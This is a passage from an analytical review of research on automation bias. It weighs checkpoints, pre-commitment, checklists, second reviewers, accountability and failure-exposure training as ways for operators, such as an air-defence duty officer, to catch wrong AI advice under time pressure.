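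A checkpoint's effect on the number of correct decisions would then depend on how often the AI is wrong. With these figures, the checkpoint would break even when the AI is wrong about one time in five. If the AI were wrong 5 times in 100, the same checkpoint would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. An air-defence post might still want it, because shooting down an airliner is so much worse than most other mistakes, but it would have to accept more rejected warnings in return for fewer commission errors.

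The three checkpoints did not differ significantly on any measure, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that takes a second to press. It also doesn't show that they work equally well. On average, fewer than 50 people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. All the versions with AI also included an explanation, so the results show what a checkpoint adds to advice with reasons, whereas the officer's software may give her only a label.

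### Who benefited, and what users disliked

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether checkpoints help some people more than others. They used a short questionnaire to measure participants' Need for Cognition, a personality trait describing how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median. In the half that enjoyed it more, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 77 per cent without a checkpoint to 57 per cent with one. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that was not significant. This second half had followed wrong suggestions less often to begin with, but more often chose some other wrong ingredient.

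The paper concludes that checkpoints may widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. When the AI was wrong, both halves of the participants found the right ingredient significantly more often with a checkpoint, rising from 8 to 29 per cent in one half and from 9 to 26 per cent in the other. The researchers also tested each half separately, but a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the two halves differ.

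Participants rated the versions with checkpoints as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but these differences were not significant. However, the half who enjoyed effortful thinking trusted the AI significantly less with a checkpoint and liked the system less, although they gained more from the checkpoints. Overall, the participants who handled the AI's errors best tended to like and trust the system least. An organisation that chooses an interface based on staff preference could therefore choose the one with which staff miss the most errors.

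### Judging first

Pre-commitment has some earlier support. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Researchers often use this sequence, but their experiments don't seem to have settled whether it helps. In 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first and then saw the advice.

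In most of these experiments, however, researchers collect a first answer so that they can see who changed their mind. Only four of the 22 showed people the advice from the start, so most have no comparison group that did not pre-commit. The results can still show that pre-commitment is not enough by itself. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had all made their own estimates first and still gave up correct judgements for wrong advice. But they saw the advice after a two-week gap, so few of them can have remembered what they had said about a particular image. An officer who entered her classification a second ago is in a stronger position because she still remembers it.

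### Partial explanations

Another approach is to give only part of the explanation, so that the user has to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network of points, and in the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

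This design has an advantage for the duty officer, because it doesn't impose a fixed wait. The software might show that it labelled the track hostile because of its speed and heading, and leave her to look up the transponder code. But the participants in both studies had everything they needed in front of them, and could add up the lengths along a path or reread a sentence. The officer may not be able to reconstruct the missing part in a minute, and if the software has left out the one fact that would have exposed its mistake, the omission makes her task harder. The approach seems best suited to advice that a person can check quickly from information already on the screen.

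### Checking an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan before they carry out a task, and users are supposed to spot its mistakes, including missing steps that may cause harm. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first test of forcing functions on such plans. They gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, such as analysing app reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. Each task came with a plan and a draft that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. In three tasks, they had planted an error in the plan (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the draft followed the faulty plan.

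Participants first rated how ready the work was for use. One group then only clicked "Proceed". A second group picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed in including it. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote comments. The researchers used the comments to judge whether participants had found the error.

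People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who had clicked "Proceed" without a checkpoint. The paper's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore rests on its comparison with the what-if question.

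A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues makes the result harder to interpret. Their statistical model of correct judgements, which allowed for differences between people and between tasks, exactly reverses the order of the four groups. In the model, the odds of judging the work correctly were 0.45 times as high for people who had looked for assumptions as for people who had no checkpoint. The paper presents the model as consistent with the raw figures and does not explain the reversal. The model may have counted wrong judgements instead of right ones, which would also explain why it reverses the difference between faulty and sound plans. If so, the assumptions exercise clearly beat having no checkpoint, but if the model is correct as printed, the exercise did harm. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

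The what-if exercise is the closest of these tests to asking what evidence would change a decision, and its results are discouraging. None of the three checkpoints that Buçinca and colleagues reported asked people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, though Ghosh and colleagues write that the experiment showed a benefit from doing so. In interviews with twelve other participants, some said the what-if exercise made them think harder about the plan, while one said it interrupted their thinking. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that imagining how a change would affect all the later steps may be too demanding for someone who has to review work quickly.

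Participants rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues found the same mismatch between what people like and what works, which again suggests that staff surveys are a poor way to choose a checkpoint.

### Results from other fields

Research on reducing bias in general is more encouraging but less specific. *Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues, 2024) reviews technological measures against biased judgement in many fields. Distributed cognition is the theory that people at work think with the help of their colleagues and tools, so an organisation can reduce bias by changing the tools as well as by training the people who use them. The review concludes that technological measures show promise for practical use in high-stakes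 work. It is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have tried, so it does not give a success rate that a hospital or an air-defence post could apply to its own checkpoint.

An older review, *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, covers 87 studies and counts 60 interventions as at least partly successful. The interventions tested included 36 cognitive strategies, such as having people consider the opposite of what they believe, and 33 technological ones. "At least partly" is a generous standard, since Buçinca's checkpoints would meet it without having improved overall accuracy. The interventions also mainly targeted problems other than automation bias, including excessive optimism, the neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with) and the effect of describing the same risk in different words.

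It is also hard to find out which measure works best. *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions*, a review of experiments relevant to management, distinguishes debiasing from choice architecture, which means changing how options are presented, and notes a lack of comparative studies. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing functions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. But teaching has a clear advantage in a crisis because it takes place beforehand. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* describes a short online exercise in which people answer three misleading questions, learn the right answers and write down what they have learned. It improved their scores on a test of reasoning. An officer could do it before her shift without using any of her 60 seconds, although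 better scores on puzzles may not mean better judgements of radar tracks.

### Would a checkpoint work in a crisis?

Buçinca's participants earned $2.50, and their mistakes harmed nobody. They had no deadline, but the whole session, including questionnaires, averaged 15 minutes for 26 questions, or at most about 35 seconds per question. Many of the decisions therefore took less time than the officer has. Unlike her, though, the participants could take longer over a difficult question. A checkpoint may help because it leads people to spend more time on the cases where they disagree with the machine. If so, a deadline would remove much of the benefit.

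Checkpoints could also overload the people using them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people have limited time and attention, and may accept a system's output without checking it when a task requires more than they can process. A checkpoint adds to the task, so if the officer is already close to her limit, it could lead her to accept the output uncritically, which it was meant to prevent. Experiments so far haven't shown this overload. Buçinca's participants found the task no more difficult with a checkpoint than without one, and Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental load between their four groups. But these participants were not under pressure, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not capture the time pressures of real work.

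People may come to click through even a good checkpoint without thinking. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes how Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Buçinca's participants saw each kind of checkpoint only 13 times, including a practice question, but the duty officer might see hers that often in one night. Nearly every time, the software would be right and the check would seem pointless.

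Ghosh and colleagues offer a little evidence against this worry. Their participants had to examine the assumptions behind only one step of each plan, but on average they examined more than one. However, they worked in a single session of about an hour and could earn a bonus for good comments. Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards and feedback suggests that such incentives make people more careful. None of these experiments followed people for the months it would take to form a habit of clicking through.

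Buçinca and colleagues suggest using checkpoints only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, for instance when the AI is uncertain. This would save time and might keep the checks from becoming routine. The officer would classify a track herself first only when the software's confidence was low or the track was close to an airline route. But if the faulty transponder makes the airliner look exactly like an attacker, the software's confidence will be high even though it is wrong, and no checkpoint will appear. A rule based on consequences would avoid this problem by requiring a check on any recommendation to engage, however high the software's confidence.

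Of the experiments discussed here, the one by Swaroop and colleagues most clearly combines a checkpoint with real time pressure. In that experiment, pre-commitment took extra time and did not reliably improve accuracy.

The study by Cao and colleagues helps to explain how a forced pause might work under a deadline, although it did not test a checkpoint directly. If their results carry over, a 30-second wait within a 60-second limit would strengthen the officer's trust in her own judgement, because she has longer to look at the track alone. It would also keep her closer to the software's label, because she has less time to resolve a disagreement, so the net effect could go either way. Pre-commitment seems the better choice for her, because she can enter her classification as soon as she has one and use the rest of the minute to resolve any disagreement with the software.

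## Do checklists and second reviewers reduce error in an emergency?

When the duty officer's own label and the software's disagree, she has about half a minute to find out which is right. A checklist or a colleague could help her use that time. Crisis checklists have mostly helped in simulated emergencies, but the evidence on checklists for routine surgery is mixed. The evidence for second reviewers is weaker. In a flight-simulator experiment, two people watching the same automated aid did not make significantly fewer errors than one.

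### How a checklist helps under stress

Recognising a step on a list is easier than recalling it from memory. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* suggests that lists may be especially useful in emergencies, because stress affects attention and memory retrieval. A list also fixes the order of the steps, so a person can find her place again after an interruption. A card for disputed tracks might have the officer check the transponder code, then the flight plan, then the height and speed, and then call the aircraft by radio. She already knows these steps, but with an alarm sounding she might go straight to the radio and forget the flight plan.

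Crises such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding are common in a large hospital but can be rare for any one clinician. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested whether checklists reduce error in such crises. Seventeen operating-room teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals went through 106 simulated crises. The researchers randomly assigned each team to manage half of its scenarios with a set of checklists and half from memory.

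Teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had checklists. Every team did better with the checklists. After the researchers adjusted for hospital, scenario, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). Every team worked both with and without checklists, so the result can't be due to better teams getting them.

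The trial measured whether teams took the recommended steps, not whether patients survived. Hoffman notes in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* that the researchers chose situations that called for a rapid, coordinated response. A checklist should help most in these situations, if people already know how to do each step.

*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes other simulations in which intensive-care staff completed 9 key items with a checklist and 7 without one, and surgical-ward staff omitted 10 per cent of critical steps with a similar aid and 33 per cent without it. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial using simulations in primary-care staff's own workplaces, found no significant effect. The earlier studies, according to this paper, used volunteers in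 simulated environments, so their results may not carry over to people at their normal place of work.

Lack of practical skill may also have contributed. Staff in the primary-care trial started chest compressions without delay, but many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and they used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76 per cent of the time. A checklist can remind staff to give adrenaline, but it won't correct how they use the injector.

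### Wrong lists, empty ticks and new events

Somebody has to recognise the problem before a checklist can help. If the officer takes out the card for a hostile aircraft when the track is an airliner with a faulty transponder, the card will help her do the wrong thing quickly. If software chooses the card using its own label for the track, a wrong label will also bring up the wrong card, and the officer may take the card as confirmation of the label. A card headed "disputed track" is safer than one headed "hostile aircraft", because its steps establish what the track is before anyone acts on it.

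People also tick steps without doing them, or do them without looking. According to a NASA presentation (2009), crew error was the main cause of 27 major airline accidents in the United States between 1987 and 2001. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and did not catch the lapse with the checklist meant for it. The presentation also describes an MD-82 that attempted to take off from Madrid in August 2008 without its flaps set for take-off. The automatic warning for this error did not sound. The same two failures occurred together in two accidents in the United States, in 1987 and 1988.

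These crews' two defences failed together. But accident counts cannot show how often checklists work, because nobody records the flights on which a crew read the list, noticed the flaps were not set, and set them.

A checklist can't cover an event its writers didn't foresee. Staff at the officer's post could write a card for faulty transponders after the first such case, but not before somebody had thought of the problem. For a new problem, a checklist can at best direct people to general questions, such as what they know for certain and how long they can wait.

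### The surgical checklist in Ontario

Hospitals also use checklists before routine operations, where researchers have measured patient outcomes. The best known is the World Health Organization's 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after hospitals introduced it, and found that complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

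Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of surgical checklists across a whole province. Ontario's health ministry had decided to publish each hospital's compliance, and hospitals introduced checklists between June 2008 and September 2010. At each of 101 hospitals, the researchers compared a three-month period that ended three months before the checklist was introduced with one that began three months after. The earlier periods included 109,341 procedures and the later ones 106,370.

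| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Haynes and colleagues: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues: deaths, adjusted | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Urbach and colleagues: complications, adjusted | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a smaller benefit. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the later period.

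Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and about 61 per cent had day surgery, so there was less harm to prevent, but this explains only a small part of the result. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, close to the starting rate in the study by Haynes and colleagues, and it fell only to 1.58 per cent.

Implementation is a more plausible explanation. Ontario required no formal team training, and hospitals had no standard way of introducing the checklists, although 97 of the 101 ran an educational programme or took some other special measure. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports doubts about those figures from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied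 the study. A hospital that must publish its compliance has a reason to make sure someone ticks the boxes, whether or not the team stops to talk.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death in those operations were 0.23 times those before the checklist was introduced, but they did not fall when the list was partly complete or blank. This difference does not by itself show that using a checklist properly saves lives, because staff may be most likely to skip the list when a patient is already dying. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

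The design of the early studies could also have exaggerated the benefit. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from other improvements made in the meantime. Staff who know researchers are watching may work more carefully, and journals are more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more. If only the first six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

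Apart from the study by Haynes and colleagues, the studies that found large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* adds that outcomes improved in Haynes's study even though teams didn't complete every item, which started a debate about whether the checklist or a change of culture caused the improvement. Enthusiasm alone doesn't seem to explain it, because Ontario's early adopters did no better than its late ones.

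Researchers still disagree about whether the surgical checklist works. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* calls the international evidence for it substantial and robust, while Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown that it worked. Their study had no control group, so it cannot settle the question. It does show that staff can complete the checklist nearly every time with almost no change in results. An air-defence post that counts completed cards will therefore learn little about whether its officers are checking tracks.

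### Do two people catch more than one?

A colleague, unlike a checklist, seems able to notice what the first person misses. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 crews of two. In four simulated flights, they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

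On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to each directive made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce how often they followed wrong directives. Skitka reports that a parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

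Psychologists have given reasons both for and against expecting a second reviewer to help. People can be more motivated when others are present, but they also tend to make less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing. In a 1989 study that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when the task was to spot brief flashes on a screen.

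The experiment's design limited how much the second person could help. The co-pilots had to work on 75 multiplication problems while they monitored the display, and only the pilots could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed an error had to speak up. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, such as half an error fewer out of six. But it very probably would have detected the larger benefit people usually expect from a second reviewer.

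### Why two reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose the duty officer's software makes 100 wrong recommendations, and she accepts 20 of them when working alone. The post then requires a second, equally capable officer to also approve every recommendation. If their errors were independent, he would accept 20 per cent of the 20 she accepted, so only 4 wrong recommendations would get past both.

However, some wrong recommendations are much more convincing than others. For example, 20 of the 100 might concern aircraft that look exactly like attackers on the screen, and each officer might accept 80 per cent of these but only 5 per cent of the rest.

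| Illustrative figures | Convincing errors | Obvious errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| One officer accepts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Both officers accept | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

Each officer still accepts 20 in 100, but 13 now get past both, over three times as many as the simple multiplication predicted. In general, for two equally good reviewers who do not confer:

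share accepted by both = (average acceptance rate)² + variance of that rate across cases

Here that is 0.20² + 0.09 = 0.13. The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot. When both officers read the same label on the same screen, whatever convinces one will probably convince the other, so the variance is high.

The calculation also assumes that the second officer ignores the first one's decision. If he copies her approval half of the time, about 16 or 17 errors get through, so doubling the post's staff prevents three or four.

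Skitka's results fit this account. By a rough calculation from the overall average, individuals would have followed about 3.9 wrong directives and crews about 2.6 if crew members had erred independently and either could have stopped a wrong response. An experiment of this size would probably have detected such a gap. The experiment cannot show whether the crew members trusted the aid for the same reasons, made less effort or failed to speak up.

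The remedy, then, is to give the second reviewer different information. Another of Skitka's experiments suggests how much this could help. Eighty students worked alone, some with the aid and some without it. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. The events were therefore easy to see for anyone looking.

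Students who had the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7 against 83.7), so removing it altogether would have been a mistake. But even a legal requirement that two people verify a result adds little protection if both check it against the same screen. An air-defence post could instead give one officer the software's labels, have the other classify tracks from the raw radar picture, and compare the results only afterwards. The second officer could then also catch a hostile aircraft that the software never flagged, which he cannot do if his only job is to approve recommendations.

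Letting either officer block an engagement can also cause more correct warnings to be rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 5 correct warnings in 100, the two together could reject nearly 10.

### Does accountability make people check?

Organisations often hope that people will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested this on airline pilots of modern cockpits with electronic displays. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors, and the researchers varied whether they had to account for their performance. This requirement had no significant effect. The researchers later found in the data that pilots who said they felt accountable had made fewer errors, whether or not they had been required to account for their performance.

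That second finding is weaker evidence, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and make fewer errors. But it fits Skitka's finding that, among students working alone with the aid, those who felt it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Professional pilots may already feel responsible for their aircraft, in which case an experimenter's instruction would add little.

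An experiment closer to the duty officer's work was more encouraging. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes how 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if the researchers held them accountable. However, an aid that is wrong 40 per cent of the time frequently reminds people to check it, and the officer gets very few such reminders from her software.

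More recent studies give mixed evidence on whether accountability makes people check AI output. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, studied service employees who deliberately leave AI output unchecked even when it contains systematic errors. Across six experiments, they traced this behaviour to a lack of accountability for monitoring the output. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, however, stressing people's responsibility for the decision did not make them check more. Responsibility for a decision may be too vague to change what someone does in the next minute. Asking the officer to explain afterwards which facts she compared is more specific, and might work better if she doesn't expect blame for having overruled the software.

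### Tests with AI advice

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a crisis checklist, or a second reviewer, reduces people's errors when they receive sometimes-wrong AI advice in an emergency. The closest studies test other questions. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, for example, tests a new way of displaying the checklist to a surgical team, not whether the checklist helps the team reject bad advice.

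*Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on how people review AI suggestions, asked some participants only to flag errors and others to type in the correct value as well. Those who also had to type in the value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A sign-off screen for a second reviewer would create the same imbalance if approval took one click and rejection required a written reason. The post could ask for a reason in both cases, or let the second officer reject first and explain once the minute is over.

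In the same experiment, attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. If this holds for trained staff, a post that can spare only one second reviewer should choose someone who is sceptical of AI.

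## Can training prepare operators to question the machine under stress?

Training can make people check a machine's advice more thoroughly, at least for a few hours. In a Berlin laboratory, trainees who had seen an alarm system fail were much better at noticing its next failure than trainees who had only been warned that it could fail. But they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis from the same system. The US Navy has studied training under stress with experienced officers, but it looked mainly at how well crews worked together and handled threats rather than at whether they rejected wrong advice.

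### Four kinds of training

Training can address at least four weaknesses. A warning, or a course in AI literacy (a basic understanding of how AI systems work and where they go wrong), changes what the duty officer knows about her software. Failure exposure, in which trainees work with software that makes mistakes, is supposed to change how much she checks. Rehearsal under stress should help her keep using her skills when an alarm is sounding and time is short. Team training addresses whether someone who notices a problem speaks up, and whether the person who decides listens.

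An officer who has had only part of this training can still fail. She may know that the software mislabels airliners but not check the flight plan, or she may check it but say nothing because her commander sounds certain.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is probably true if preventing the bias means eliminating it, but experiments from the same period show that some training reduces it.

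### Letting trainees see the software fail

The Berlin experiments used a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system ran by itself until something broke. An automated aid then named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings people had opened. Participants also had to attend to two small extra tasks.

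Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), first taught 24 engineering students to find and repair faults by hand. On a second day, the students practised with a diagnostic aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records.

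The test followed immediately and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, but it raised no alarm for the tenth or thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last. The table shows the errors of the 23 students whose results the researchers kept.

| Error in the test | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
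| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms also checked more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14. The other students did almost as well at the second silent fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. At an air-defence post, though, the first silent fault could leave a hostile aircraft unnoticed.

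Practice with missed alarms did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. That depended on how thoroughly they had checked earlier diagnoses. Students who rejected the wrong one had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses in training went on to check its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed and go on trusting the others. The duty officer would therefore need to practise with both an airliner that the software labels hostile and a hostile aircraft that it never flags.

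In a later experiment, *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students a similar task, but the early failure came during the working session instead of in training. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. After a further five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed it (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent).

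Among students who completed the two-hour session, those whose aid failed early checked 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, and the others checked 92.0 per cent. The difference lasted all session, even though trust in the aid slowly recovered. The extra checking did not take significantly longer, which would matter to an officer with 60 seconds.

Only eleven students in this experiment followed the wrong diagnosis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that an aid's failures affect people more than its correct advice does, but this result comes from the same laboratory. If it holds elsewhere, a few well-chosen failures in training could affect operators more than many shifts in which the aid works correctly. The Berlin researchers did not report how often students who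 had experienced failures rejected correct diagnoses, so the method might also increase underreliance.

More checking does not always help. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to detect the error. When the researchers questioned them, four seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An officer can likewise open the flight plan as part of a routine and not notice that it matches the track.

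Warnings or instruction helped somewhat in the experiments by Kupfer and colleagues and by Skitka. But every student in the Berlin experiments had heard a warning, and most of those in the 2008 experiment who had only the warning missed the first silent fault.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's stress training

The Berlin students were busy but in no danger. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes believed they were in danger when they shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. On this account, the disaster was a case of underreliance, so training that only made the crew more suspicious of their computer would not have helped.

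Johnston and Paris trace the US Navy's research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to this incident and one involving another warship, the USS Stark. The programme developed stress-exposure training, in which people first learn how stress affects their bodies and behaviour and how to cope with it, then practise their task under gradually increasing stress. It also developed courses that taught critical thinking or trained team leaders. Johnston and Paris report that experiments showed improved individual and team performance.

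*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the plan for the programme's last trial. It was to compare 16 six-person teams of experienced naval officers in four 30-minute simulated air-defence scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Eight teams would receive training and a new decision-support system for their two senior members, and the other eight would receive neither.

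Together, the TADMUS courses would have taken about twelve and a half hours. The researchers selected about five and a half hours of material, prioritising decision making and teamwork over stress management. The officers would spend two and a half hours on a computer course in decision making and half an hour learning to recognise good teamwork. For the remaining two and a half hours, they would work through scenarios together and discuss each one afterwards.

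In these discussions, a crew could replay the scenario and stop it at a difficult moment, such as when they had to decide whether to warn an approaching aircraft. The rules of engagement required them to verify first that the aircraft had left its own country's airspace, but in the Gulf an aircraft could often fire at the ship before leaving it. A crew that has already discussed this problem doesn't have to solve it for the first time with an aircraft approaching. An instructor would lead the first discussion, and the team's own commander would lead the second.

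Observers would score whether and when the crews took the expected actions, and how well they exchanged information and supported each other. The researchers would also compare the commanders' ranking of threats and the crews' own ratings of their workload. Getting observers to agree on scores had been very hard in earlier work, so the team redesigned the scoring tool and improved the observers' training.

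Even a clear success in this trial would not show whether the training worked, because the experimental teams would also have the new software, and either could explain a better result. Five teams tried the software without the training in 1998, but mainly so that the researchers could refine their procedure. The plan also includes no deliberately wrong output from the software, so a crew could score well on speed, teamwork and threat ranking without ever having to reject a machine's mistake.

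Johnston and colleagues write that earlier experiments, mostly with teams of three or five, had shown that the training improved performance under stress, but they give no effect sizes. TADMUS therefore gives duty officers a well-developed way to rehearse, but no estimate of how many wrong recommendations they would catch afterwards.

### Speaking up in the cockpit

Civil aviation has its own team training, called crew resource management, which teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. Junior members learn to speak up when they see a problem, and captains learn to listen. This training might have helped the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment, who could respond to an error only by telling the pilot.

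An airline can judge such a course by pilots' answers to a questionnaire, their behaviour in a simulator or on ordinary flights, or the number of accidents they have. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A co-pilot may agree in the classroom that he should challenge a captain's mistake and still keep quiet on the flight deck. Even if co-pilots do speak up more often, one airline would need many years to detect a change in major accidents because they are so rare, and its aircraft and procedures would change in the meantime. A course that improves attitudes may well be worth having, but better attitudes don't show that the course has prevented a crash.

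The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published an interview study of how airline pilots manage errors and how instructors teach this skill. At the time, the researchers thought aviation was still some way from defining best practice in error-management training. Even a crew that communicates well will not catch a mistake that both pilots miss because they trust the same display.

### West Point cadets and the public

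Kahn and colleagues tested the question TADMUS left open on people in a military setting. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed an online task in which AI advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. To make the groups more alike, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

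Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

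In the easier rounds with an AI, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages are the share of negative consultations in all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8.3 per cent of the time and the public about 18.2 per cent, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it.

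The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds. This comparison is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so these figures would mean people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. Cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice, so most probably already had the right answer and kept it because the AI agreed. The paper seems to count these cases as rejections. If so, the figures cannot show whether cadets are more or less willing than the public to accept a needed correction.

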